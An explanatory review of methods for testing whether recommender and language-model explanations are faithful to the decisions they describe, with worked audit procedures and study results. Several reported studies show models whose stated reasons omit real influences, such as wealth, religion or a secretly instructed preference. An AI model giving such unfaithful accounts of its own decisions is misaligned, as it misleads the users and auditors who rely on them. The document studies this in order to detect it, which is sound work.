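Checking an explanation against a catalogue cannot reveal whether it contradicts the predicted rating. In *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023) give an example in which PETER+, a version of PETER that also receives item features, predicted a rating of 1 and explained it with "the cast is very good". They define coherence as agreement between the text and the predicted rating.

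They sampled 200 cases from each of three datasets and judged the explanations from PETER+, those from their own model CER, and the reference texts, 1,800 in all. For a rating of 1 or 5, the text had to be entirely negative or entirely positive. For 2 or 4, it could include a minor point on the other side, and for 3 it had to be neutral, mixed or unclear. The share of coherent texts was:

| | Yelp | Amazon films | TripAdvisor |
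|---|---|---|---|
| PETER+ | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| CER | 68.0% | 63.5% | 89.0% |
| Reference texts | 73.5% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

More than a quarter of the reference texts conflicted with the ratings that their reviewers gave. These texts are short passages that a program picked out of reviews, and a passage of praise can easily come from a negative review. Models trained on these pairs of passages and ratings learn the mismatch too.

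CER is meant to correct this with an extra network that estimates the rating from the explanation alone. Training penalises the squared difference between this estimate and the recommender's prediction, which pushes the text towards the right tone. Raczyński and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may still lack factuality or causality. In the Amazon study, CER had higher precision than PETER in three categories and lower precision in two, so better coherence did not reliably make the statements more accurate.

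They also trained classifiers to check coherence automatically, using inputs such as "An example of slightly negative review is it's a fun movie". Ten classifiers with the same design gave coherence estimates for PETER+ on Yelp that ranged from 51% to 91%. On TripAdvisor, the average estimate was higher for PETER+ than for CER, although the human annotators had favoured CER. The automatic figures are too unstable to use without also checking a sample by hand.

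When a shop applies this check to recommendations, almost any enthusiastic text will pass, because the shop usually shows only items with high predicted ratings. The annotation rules also count any drawback as incoherent when the rating is 5, so an honest explanation that gives reasons for and against a top-rated headset would fail. For such texts, the auditor should compare the overall balance of the reasons with the rating. Wang and colleagues' survey of trustworthy recommendation describes a different check, which compares the explanation with the likes and dislikes in the user's review after the purchase. This tests whether the system predicted the user's opinion, so an explanation can pass even if it contradicts the system's own rating.

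### Is it a reason for this user?

An explanation can be true of the item and suitably positive, and still appeal to something the user doesn't want. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, calls this preference inconsistency. For example, a system recommends a prison drama about hope and redemption to someone who watches light, comforting films. The film may be a good choice, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering, which this person avoids. Wang distinguishes this from a generic explanation, such as "It's a popular movie", which gives no personal reason.

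Wang traces the problem to the evidence that systems retrieve before writing. Many systems use a knowledge graph, which connects items to people and attributes through links such as "directed by" or "has genre". An attribute with thousands of links appears on many paths between a user's past items and a new one, so it dominates the evidence even if the user has never cared about it.

Wang's system, PURE, selects the evidence before a language model sees it. It looks for paths that lead from a past item through a shared attribute to the recommended item, and scores each one:

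path score = fit between path and user × average specificity of its nodes

A node (an item or attribute in the graph) counts as specific if it has few links, those links stay within one subject area, and it resembles the user's interests. PURE estimates those interests from the user's history, giving more weight to past items that resemble the recommended one. Suppose a path through "Bluetooth" has a fit of 0.8 but an average specificity of 0.3, while a path through "memory-foam ear pads" scores 0.7 on both. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.24 for Bluetooth and 0.49 for the ear pads, so the ear-pad path ranks higher. PURE then picks five paths, marking down any that repeat those already chosen, and passes them to a language model as the basis for the explanation.

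To measure the results, Wang extracts the features that an explanation mentions and calculates two error rates. The factual error rate is the share of features that the item doesn't have. The preference error rate is the share that fail both of these conditions: the user has mentioned the feature favourably in past reviews, or its embedding is close enough to the average of the features the user has praised (a similarity above 0.4). PURE and G-Refer, an earlier system that also retrieves evidence from a graph, compare as follows:

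| | Books | Films and TV | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, G-Refer | 11.2% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| Factual errors, PURE | 9.8% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Preference errors, G-Refer | 45.5% | 31.5% | 55.2% |
| Preference errors, PURE | 16.8% | 14.5% | 12.1% |

G-Refer's book explanations were mostly accurate, but nearly half the features they mentioned had no apparent appeal for the user. Similarly, on Yelp, a version of PURE limited to the item's direct attributes made fewer factual errors (6.8%) than the full system but far more preference errors (39.5%). The full PURE system had the lowest rates of both types of error among the seven systems compared, and it ranked second for recommendation accuracy on all three datasets.

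Fifteen graduate students also compared explanations from PURE and G-Refer for 450 cases, with three students judging each pair. The preference error rate agreed with the majority in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in 93% of the cases where the students had a clear preference. This agreement is encouraging, but the two systems have very different error rates, so the test doesn't show whether the metric can distinguish similar systems. PURE also selects evidence for its closeness to past interests, which is much the same quality that the metric measures.

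In the running example, the shopper's history mentions battery life only in a complaint about the earbuds, but Wang's first condition requires praise. The metric will therefore count "battery life" as an error unless it is similar enough to "comfort" and "clear microphone", even though longer battery life may be what this shopper wants most. An auditor should treat a complaint about a missing quality as evidence that the shopper wants it.

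The factual error rate also covers only claims about the recommended item. One PURE explanation recommends an Italian market because, "like" a café and a bakery the user had visited, it offers Italian sandwiches. The listed history mentions coffee, pastries and bubble tea at those places, but no Italian sandwiches. Claims about past items also need to be checked, using the user history.

### Passing every check without being faithful

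Suppose the shop's recommender puts a headset first only because it sells best, with a predicted rating of 4.8, and a language model writes, "This headset is comfortable, and you like comfort." Both claims match the records and the tone suits the rating, but comfort did not influence the choice.

An accurate account of the decision would do worse:

| Explanation | Agrees with the records | Fits the rating | Appeals to this user | Faithful |
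|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This headset is comfortable, and you like comfort" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "This is our best-selling headset" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Keeping the draft with the best scores would discard the faithful one. The preference check can even hide a fault in the recommender. If the system had chosen the prison drama for its depiction of suffering, the explanation that revealed this mistake would fail the check.

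Wang describes preference consistency as a dimension of faithfulness, but the metric uses only the explanation, the item's attributes and the user's past reviews. The coherence check also uses the predicted rating, but none of the checks uses the calculation that produced that rating.

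## Testing whether an explanation reflects the decision

An auditor can test whether comfort affected the choice of headset by changing the comfort information in the recommender's input and running the recommender again. If the headset still ranks first by the same margin, the explanation "we chose this because you like comfort" is probably false, even if it agrees with the catalogue. Intervention tests like this one don't require access to the recommender's internal calculations.

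### The audit procedure

An audit of one recommendation can go like this:

1. Note the recommended item and its strongest competitor.
2. List the factors that could have mattered. Do this before reading the explanation, so that the list includes things it may leave out, such as popularity or the shop's profit margin.
3. Run the recommender several times on the unchanged input to see how much its output varies anyway.
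4. Change one factor, keep everything else the same, and run the recommender the same number of times.
5. Compare the two sets of runs. Record how often the top item changed and how far the average ranking margin moved.
6. Record whether the original explanation cited the factor. Then restore the factor and move on to the next.

Suppose a recommender language model picks the headset in 19 of 20 runs. It picks the headset in 18 of 20 runs without the review that praises comfort, and in 9 of 20 without the complaint about the earbuds' battery. The drop of one run could easily be chance, but the drop of ten is unlikely to be. If the explanation cited only comfort, it included a factor with no detectable influence and omitted one that mattered.

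Many conventional recommenders always give the same scores for the same input, so testing them takes only one run per change. If a separate language model writes the explanation, the auditor must change the recommender's input, because changing only the explaining model's prompt doesn't show what affected the recommendation.

The result also depends on how the fact is changed. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had language models match invented clients with financial advisors, then changed one fact about the client at a time. In tests with two of the models, replacing the fact the model cited first with the most different valid value changed the advisor in 62% of runs, while replacing it with "unknown" changed the advisor in 53%. Small changes, such as moving a client to the next income bracket, had less effect than large ones. Auditors should therefore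 report which change they tested.

Step 6 can go wrong if the explanation's wording varies. When Pawar and colleagues let models name three factors in their own words, 93% of the entries changed between repeated queries, often because of paraphrasing. Having the models choose from a fixed list of names reduced this to 24%. For free text, a person or a language model has to match each claim to a factor, and should count only claims that the factor influenced the choice. For example, "This headset comes in black" mentions the colour without claiming that it affected the choice.

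### Testing the reasons for choosing an advisor

The main experiment used 100 client profiles with 18 facts each, a fixed set of 13 advisors, and eight models, counting four reasoning settings of GPT-5.4 separately. Each model chose an advisor and ranked the three facts that had influenced it most. For every fact, Pawar and colleagues then measured two things over three runs:

necessity = share of runs in which changing the fact changed the advisor

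sufficiency = share of runs in which keeping only that fact, with the other 17 unknown, gave the same advisor

The facts that the models cited more often in their explanations also tended to be more influential, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between citation frequency and necessity across the 18 facts. But individual explanations were much less reliable. The correlation between the stated order of the three cited facts and their measured necessity averaged 0.35. In 57.6% of responses, at least one uncited fact had a higher necessity score than the lowest-scoring cited fact. The same was true of sufficiency scores in 58.1% of responses.

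These last two figures may make the models' citations look somewhat worse than they are. They compare the weakest of three cited facts with the best of 15 uncited ones, and with only three runs per fact, the best of 15 may have scored high partly by chance. The three cited facts had an average necessity of 0.58, about the same as the three strongest uncited facts (0.56). So the models tended to cite facts with high necessity, but not reliably those with the highest.

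More reasoning improved the selection of facts to cite. With GPT-5.4, the share of responses in which an uncited fact scored higher on sufficiency than a cited one fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the cited facts did not improve as steadily.

### Two kinds of error and one correlation

An explanation can omit a factor that influenced the choice, such as the shop's profit margin or a bias. It can also cite a factor that had no influence, which gives the shopper a false reason and may lead an engineer to fix the wrong part of the system.

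Suppose an auditor makes 100 interventions across many recommendations and records the results:

| | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Influential | 30 | 10 |
| Not influential | 20 | 40 |

An older measure, the Counterfactual Test, uses only the top row. The explanations cite 30 of the 40 influential factors, so they score 75%. But an explanation that repeated the entire input would score 100%. *The Probabilities Also Matter*, a 2024 paper on measuring faithfulness, therefore proposed using the correlation between a factor's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation, which also penalises citing factors that had no influence.

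Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified this to Phi-CCT, which treats both influence and mention as yes or no. If a, b, c and d are the four cells of the table, read row by row, then:

Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

= (30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

A score of 1 means the explanations cite every influential factor and no others. A score of 0 means cited factors are just as likely to be influential as uncited ones.

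The auditor should publish the table along with the score. If the 10 and the 20 were swapped, Phi-CCT would still be 0.41, but the explanations would omit twice as many influences.

The score also depends on how many of the tested factors are influential. Suppose explanations still cite 75% of influential factors and a third of the others, but only 4 of the 100 factors are influential. The explanations then cite 3 influential factors and 32 others, and Phi-CCT falls to 0.17. This problem arises in practice for Siegel and colleagues, who insert random words into the input. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed a large model's answer. When so few factors are influential, the correlation favours short explanations, because they cite fewer factors that had no influence.

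Their alternative, F-AUROC, uses the two citation rates directly. They request explanations of different lengths, plot the two rates for each length, and measure the area under the resulting curve. With only one length, the area is (1 + 0.75 − 0.33) / 2, or 0.71, for both examples above. A score of 0.5 means the explanations give no information about what influenced the decision.

Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones generally gave more faithful explanations on these measures. The tasks were common-sense questions, which create little incentive for concealment. Even so, one large model changed its answer when "greyish" appeared before "building", and its explanation didn't mention the word.

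For a recommender, the auditor can measure influence by the change in the ranking margin instead of as a yes or no, which also captures influences too weak to change the top item. Developers can also use agreement between the factors that influence a decision and those the explanation mentions as a training reward, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) does.

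### Measuring the effect of a concept

A shopper may mention a liking for comfort in several reviews, so deleting one word or one review won't remove it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes whole concepts. A helper model lists the concepts in a question, such as the ages of two job candidates. It then rewrites the question to change or remove one concept while leaving the others alone. The model under test answers each version 50 times.

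The effect of a concept is the difference between the answers before and after, averaged over the rewritten versions:

effect = average of Σ P′(answer) × log [P′(answer) / P(answer)]

P is the probability of an answer to the original question, and P′ is its probability after the change. Suppose a recommender that chooses between two headsets picks the first in 80% of runs. The effect of changing the comfort concept is 0.22 if that share falls to 50%, but 0.007 if it falls only to 75%.

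The helper model also counts how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between these rates and the effects. A single question may have only three concepts, which is very little data for a correlation, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One checks the oven and the other asks for help with measurements. The question asks which man is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, with these results:

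| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations implying influence |
|---|---|---|
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| Their tasks | 0.03 | 100% |
| The activity they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |

The explanations never cited the concept that mattered to the decision, only one that hardly did. The correlation between a concept's effect on the decision and how often the explanations cited it is −0.5, or −0.34 with pooling. When the question didn't mention the men's wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help. In its explanations, GPT-4o had attributed its caution to the question's ambiguity, but the mention of wealth evidently played a part.

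The study covered 30 questions on social bias and 30 on medicine:

| | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty is too large to rank the models. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 on social bias runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The type of error may also matter more than the score. GPT-3.5 scored highest, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the influence of safety training.

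### Can an observer predict the next choice?

The tests so far check an explanation factor by factor. A simulatability test instead checks whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a recommender really chose the headset for its battery life, a reader who knows this should be better at predicting its choice for a shopper who doesn't care about batteries.

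Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. They built 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two features, and both came from the data, which avoids strange artificial inputs. Five other models saw the first case and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

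normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids active measures. When the men and women traded places, it chose to swerve into the men.

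A further experiment makes the favourable result harder to interpret. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference was consistent across five model families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But explanations from a model with no access to the decision process still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. This may be because models trained on similar data decide in similar ways, so one model's explanation also describes another's decision fairly well.

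This matters a great deal for post-hoc explanations of a collaborative filter, because the explaining model is always separate from the recommender and makes decisions differently. An auditor who uses a simulatability test should include the same control, a language model that has only the item and the user history. If its explanations help observers predict the recommendations just as well, the shop's explanation adds no information about the recommender.

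The score also depends on the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with yes-or-no knowledge questions. Explanations helped both people and models predict the answers, but they raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by only about 15, since the stronger model could already predict more without them. The gain also varied with how the researchers had altered the questions. Scores for two recommenders are therefore comparable only if the same observers judge both on the same kinds of cases.

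### Asking the model what would have changed its choice

An auditor can also ask the model what would have had to be different for it to recommend the other headset. The answer is easy to check by making that change and running the recommender again.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models this kind of question about predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. The cases had only two to four features, so the researchers could run every combination and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

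When simply asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far too large. OpenAI's o3 always reversed the prediction, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such answers explain little, because a house that large would obviously be expensive. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change in only 3% of cases.

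When asked for the smallest change that would alter a decision, the models often suggested one that was too small. On the income data, the share of suggested changes that altered the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest change 15% of the time. A shopper who followed such advice might remove one purchase from their history and still see the same headset at the top of their recommendations.

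Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had earlier tested seven models on six datasets, including sentiment analysis and mathematics, in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* In one case, the model had to rewrite a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would become 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26. For most models, under 10% of the rewritten maths problems produced the intended answer.

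Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that success rates changed considerably when the earlier answer and the request for a rewrite were still in the conversation. The auditor should check the change in a new conversation, because otherwise the model may just repeat the result it has already predicted.

### Why the results differ

Some of these results look good for self-explanations and others look bad, but they answer different questions:

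| Test | What a high score means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one fact (Pawar and colleagues) | The explanation cites the strongest factors | An uncited fact beat a cited one in 58% of responses |
| Concept effects (Matton and colleagues) | Explanations cite concepts more often when they matter more | Correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 |
| Simulatability (Mayne, Kang and colleagues) | The explanation helps predict similar cases | Gains of 11% to 37% |
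| Self-generated counterfactuals (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues) | The model knows exactly where its decision would change | Smallest change found in 15% of cases |

All four results could apply to the same explanation. Suppose a model classifies a patient as high-risk and cites age and blood pressure. The explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer for a younger patient, which is a simulatability gain. But it may still omit cholesterol, which mattered more than age, and the model may be unable to predict the blood pressure at which its answer would change. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the table doesn't show that one test is stricter than another.

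The choice of test can reverse a comparison between two explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They argue that the auditor should justify the choice of test by the explanation's claim and how people will use it. For example, an auditor would test "Without your past purchases we would not have shown this" by removing the purchases, and "Your past purchases were enough for us to show this" by removing everything else.

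### When either of two reasons would be enough

Testing one factor at a time can fail badly when a recommendation has more support than it needs. Suppose a recommender gives a headset 0.80 points if it matches the shopper's history or if similar users bought it. It gives no extra points if both are true. Suitable attributes add 0.10, and the strongest competitor always scores 0.70. This headset has all three kinds of support:

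| Information available | Headset's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| No history | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| No similar users | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| No attributes | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| No history and no similar users | 0.10 | −0.60 |

Removing either history or similar users alone does not change the recommendation. Testing one factor at a time would therefore lead us to conclude that only the attributes mattered, although the headset could not have been recommended without at least one of the other two.

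The same example shows how two of Shanklin and colleagues' measures can disagree. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the cited factor is kept, and a smaller fall is better. The score falls by 0.10 for history and 0.80 for attributes, so the explanation that cites history looks better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when only the cited factor is removed, and a larger fall is better. The score falls by 0 for history and 0.10 for attributes, so the explanation that cites attributes looks better.

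The problem also affects tests of written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that if a model has k separate lines of reasoning that each lead to the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. Reasoning that the model used can therefore appear to have no effect on its answer.

Recording the ranking margin solves the problem for some recommenders. If history and similar users each added 0.50 points to the headset's score and the competitor scored 0.40, removing either would leave the headset in first place but reduce its margin from 0.60 to 0.10, so the auditor would notice both influences. The margin doesn't help in the table above, because the second reason adds nothing once the first is present.

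Averaging over combinations, as SHAP does, gives history and similar users 0.40 each, so neither looks idle. But the average can't distinguish a recommender that needs either reason from one that needs both. Suppose a second recommender awards the 0.80 points only if both are present:

| Test | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove history | Headset stays first | Headset loses |
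| Remove history and similar users | Headset loses | Headset loses |
| Keep only history | Headset stays first | Headset loses |
| Average contribution of history | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Removing the two factors together shows that they matter as a group, and comparing the result with the single-factor tests shows how they work together. However, testing every combination is laborious, since 18 factors form 153 pairs and over 262,000 possible combinations. Fewer tests are needed if each factor is first removed on its own, and then two more tests are run for each explanation, one that removes all the cited factors together and one that keeps only those.

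Cahlik and colleagues also test films jointly, by searching for a set whose removal pushes the top recommendation out of the list. Removing many films at once leaves much less history, so the auditor should check that removing the same number of random films has a smaller effect.

To reverse an outcome, a change such as removing a factor must affect at least one factor in every minimal set of factors that is enough to secure that outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) applies this rule to rule systems that deny requests, but it also holds for recommendations. If the sets are {history} and {similar users}, the change must affect both. If they are {history, price} and {similar users, price}, changing the price may be enough.

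Such cases can be very common. In Arunkumar V's version of the US public housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of circumstances that lead to a denial have at least two independent reasons. In one example, a language model correctly explains that a family's assets exceed the limit. The family could reduce its assets, reapply and be denied again because it also owns a home. Checking whether the cited reasons were correct was no better than chance at identifying explanations with this problem. No comparable count exists for recommenders, but a popular item that also suits the user's taste may well have two independent reasons for being recommended.

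If the tests show that either reason was enough, the explanation should present both as sufficient: "Your past purchases or the choices of similar shoppers would each have been enough to put this headset first." *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a small network with two interchangeable pathways. When the evidence fits both pathways equally well, an explanation should report that either suffices, because naming only one would be arbitrary.

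### Do these tests suit language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing perturbation tests, which change the input and compare the outputs, are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. A model can give different answers to the same input, so a change in the output may be due to chance. Even a missing comma may change the answer, so the wording of an edit may matter more than the factor being tested. The answer may also come from the model's training rather than the input, or change because the edited text is unnatural.

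The objection applies mainly when a language model makes the choice. If a conventional recommender with fixed scores chose the headset, the auditor can rerun it, and neither randomness nor prompt wording affects the result.

For language models, the best reply is to measure these effects and compare them with the effect of the factor. The unchanged runs in step 3 of the audit do this for randomness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues similarly estimated how well a perfect predictor could do, given that the model's answers vary. For two models, the highest possible gains were 78% and 91%, while the measured gains were about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

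To account for prompt sensitivity, the auditor can repeat the test with several wordings and use harmless edits of similar size as a control. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded one prediction task 50 times. Of the proposed changes that had failed to reverse the model's prediction, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. This result covers only one model and one dataset, but it shows that an explanation can fail for reasons other than the prompt's wording.

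Reliance on training knowledge undermines the explanation more than the test. If a model recommends the headset regardless of the reviews, an explanation that cites the reviews is unfaithful, and the test correctly detects this. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation. Unnatural inputs remain a difficulty, but auditors can reduce it by using the histories of real shoppers who differ in only a few respects.

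The objection counts against tests that rely on a single run or one kind of edit. Even the three runs per change in the advisor study are few for judging a single recommendation. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so it is hard to do without some test of faithfulness.

### Stability is a different property

Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, also change the user history, but they measure how similar the explanation's text remains. They asked four language models to explain recommendations to 20 simulated shoppers, then altered each history in five ways: adding random clicks, shuffling the order, adding purchases from categories the shopper rarely used, replacing purchases with items from other categories, and deleting details such as ratings. The models explained the same item again, and the researchers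 compared the two texts for shared words, keywords, phrasing and length. On a scale where 1 means identical, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.53.

The recommended item stayed fixed, and no recommender ran again on the altered history, so the scores measure how much the text changed but not whether it should have changed. A faithful explanation should give the same reasons as before if a few accidental clicks don't affect the recommender's calculation. But when half the shopper's purchases now come from other categories, the reasons for the recommendation may be quite different, and a faithful explanation would have to change with them.

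An explanation such as "this is a great product" would score 1 under every alteration yet give no information about the decision. A faithful explanation could score poorly just because the model worded the same reasons differently. Such rewording may well account for much of the measured instability, since the scores fell by only 1.7% between the mildest and most severe alterations.

To turn this into a test of faithfulness, the auditor would have to run the recommender on each altered history and record the ranking margin next to the explanation. The cited reasons should change when, and only when, the factors behind the margin change.

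## Where stated reasons and actual influences have differed

To show that a model's stated reasons differ from what influenced its choice, researchers must test whether changing a factor changes the choice (influence) and record whether the explanation cites that factor (mention). Some of the studies below measured only one of these, so their results are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

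### Choosing for a group

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, asked language models to choose items for groups of people and explain how they had chosen. The researchers generated 1,500 groups of four people and assigned each member a random rating from 0 to 100 for every item. They divided the groups equally between sets of 25, 50 and 75 items. The items had numbers instead of names and no descriptions, so the models could base their choices only on the ratings.

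Four small models took part: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral NeMo (12 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). Each returned a top ten and an explanation of its procedure for someone who knows nothing about recommenders. Waterschoot and colleagues then compared the lists with those from four voting rules. The rules can disagree completely, as in this invented example:

| Item | Ratings | Sum | Highest | Lowest | Ratings above 70 |
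|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 90, 20, 30 | 240 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 260 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| C | 80, 80, 80, 5 | 245 | 80 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 95, 85, 60, 50 | 290 | 95 | 50 | 2 |

Item D wins if the group adds up the ratings, and item A wins if the group goes by the highest single rating. Item B wins if the group wants to spare its least happy member, and item C wins if each rating above 70 counts as a vote.

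The researchers measured agreement with NDCG, a score that reaches 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to the top of the list. The results for Gemma with 25 items were:

| Rule | Gemma's lists | Random lists |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single rating | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Highest sum | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Most ratings above a threshold | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Highest minimum rating | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Gemma's lists best matched the rule that uses the highest single rating, yet 74.2% of its explanations in these cases described averaging the ratings. The other models' lists generally came closest to the highest-sum rule, and their explanations also often described averaging.

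Summing and averaging rank the items in the same order here because all four members rated every item, so each average is the sum divided by four. The difference between the two rules is therefore no evidence of unfaithfulness. Item D has both the highest sum (290) and the highest average (72.5). The rules can give different rankings only when ratings are missing. For example, a film with two ratings of 90 has a higher average but a lower sum than a film with four ratings of 60.

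The mismatch between averaging and the highest single rating is more suspicious because those rules can produce different lists, but it isn't proof. An item with one very high rating tends to have a high average too, which helps explain why Gemma's lists also scored 0.91 against the sum. With 75 items, Gemma's lists matched both rules equally well (0.72), while 79.2% of its explanations described averaging. The scores are averages over 500 groups, so they don't show which explanations came with which lists.

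An intervention test could settle the question. Changing item D's ratings to 75, 75, 70 and 70 would leave the sum at 290 but lower the highest rating from 95 to 75. If item D then regularly fell in Gemma's list, averaging could not be the whole procedure. Waterschoot and colleagues didn't run this test. They measured what the explanations mentioned and which rule the lists resembled, but not what influenced the lists.

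Some explanations were too vague to test. With 25 items, 76.2% of Llama's explanations gave popularity as the reason without defining it, as in "I recommended the most popular items". In the table, item B is the most popular by number of ratings above 60, item C by number above 70, and item D by total number of ratings. Nearly any list fits some definition of popularity, so no result could show that the explanation is wrong. A developer can avoid this by requiring explanations to include the rule and any threshold.

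Llama's explanations became more specific with more items. At 75 items, only 23.0% cited popularity without defining it and 73.8% described averaging, but 74.8% also mentioned similarity between users or items. The share of Mistral's explanations that mentioned diversity rose from 11.2% to 63.8%. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models combined several procedures, which could partly explain why their lists moved away from the highest-sum rule. The models may also have made more mistakes with 300 ratings to process, and cited criteria they never applied. The items had no descriptions, so it is hard to see what diversity could mean for them.

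### Influences that go unmentioned

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, measured whether a factor influenced a model's decisions and whether the model mentioned it. They tested seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote out its reasoning and decided whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student.

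The researchers automated the search for factors that change these decisions but rarely appear in the reasoning:

1. A language model reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests factors that might matter.
2. The program drops any factor that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
3. For each remaining factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes it. Another model checks that nothing else has changed.
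4. The tested model decides on both versions of many applications.
5. Where the two decisions differ, the program checks the reasoning, and drops the factor if more than 30% of these responses cite it.

Suppose the model approves 60 of 1,000 loan applications only when a factor is present and 25 only when it is absent. The effect is (60 − 25) / 1,000, or 3.5 percentage points. The researchers then use a statistical test to check whether the difference between 60 and 25 is larger than chance would produce. They make this test stricter when they test more factors, because one of many factors could easily pass by luck.

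In one case, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a reason for either decision. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed between versions.

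The main unmentioned influences were:

| Factor favoured | Task | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Hiring | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Women | Loans | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Women | Admissions | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Ethnic or religious minorities | Hiring | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Ethnic or religious minorities | Loans | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Ethnic or religious minorities | Admissions | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |
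| Proficient English | Loans | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal writing | Loans | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Knowledge of Spanish | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. They warn that the direction of an effect may partly reflect other features of the applications. Their strict statistical tests probably missed some smaller effects.

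An effect of 3.7 points also means that religion made no difference to most of the loan decisions, so leaving it out of those explanations is not a fault. The model answered each version only once, so some of the changes in decisions were probably due to chance. The study therefore shows that the explanations as a group omit a real influence, but not that any particular applicant received a false explanation.

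The method seems to work reasonably well. When the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour certain factors secretly, the method detected 85% of these preferences. It also correctly excluded all the preferences they instructed the model to state openly.

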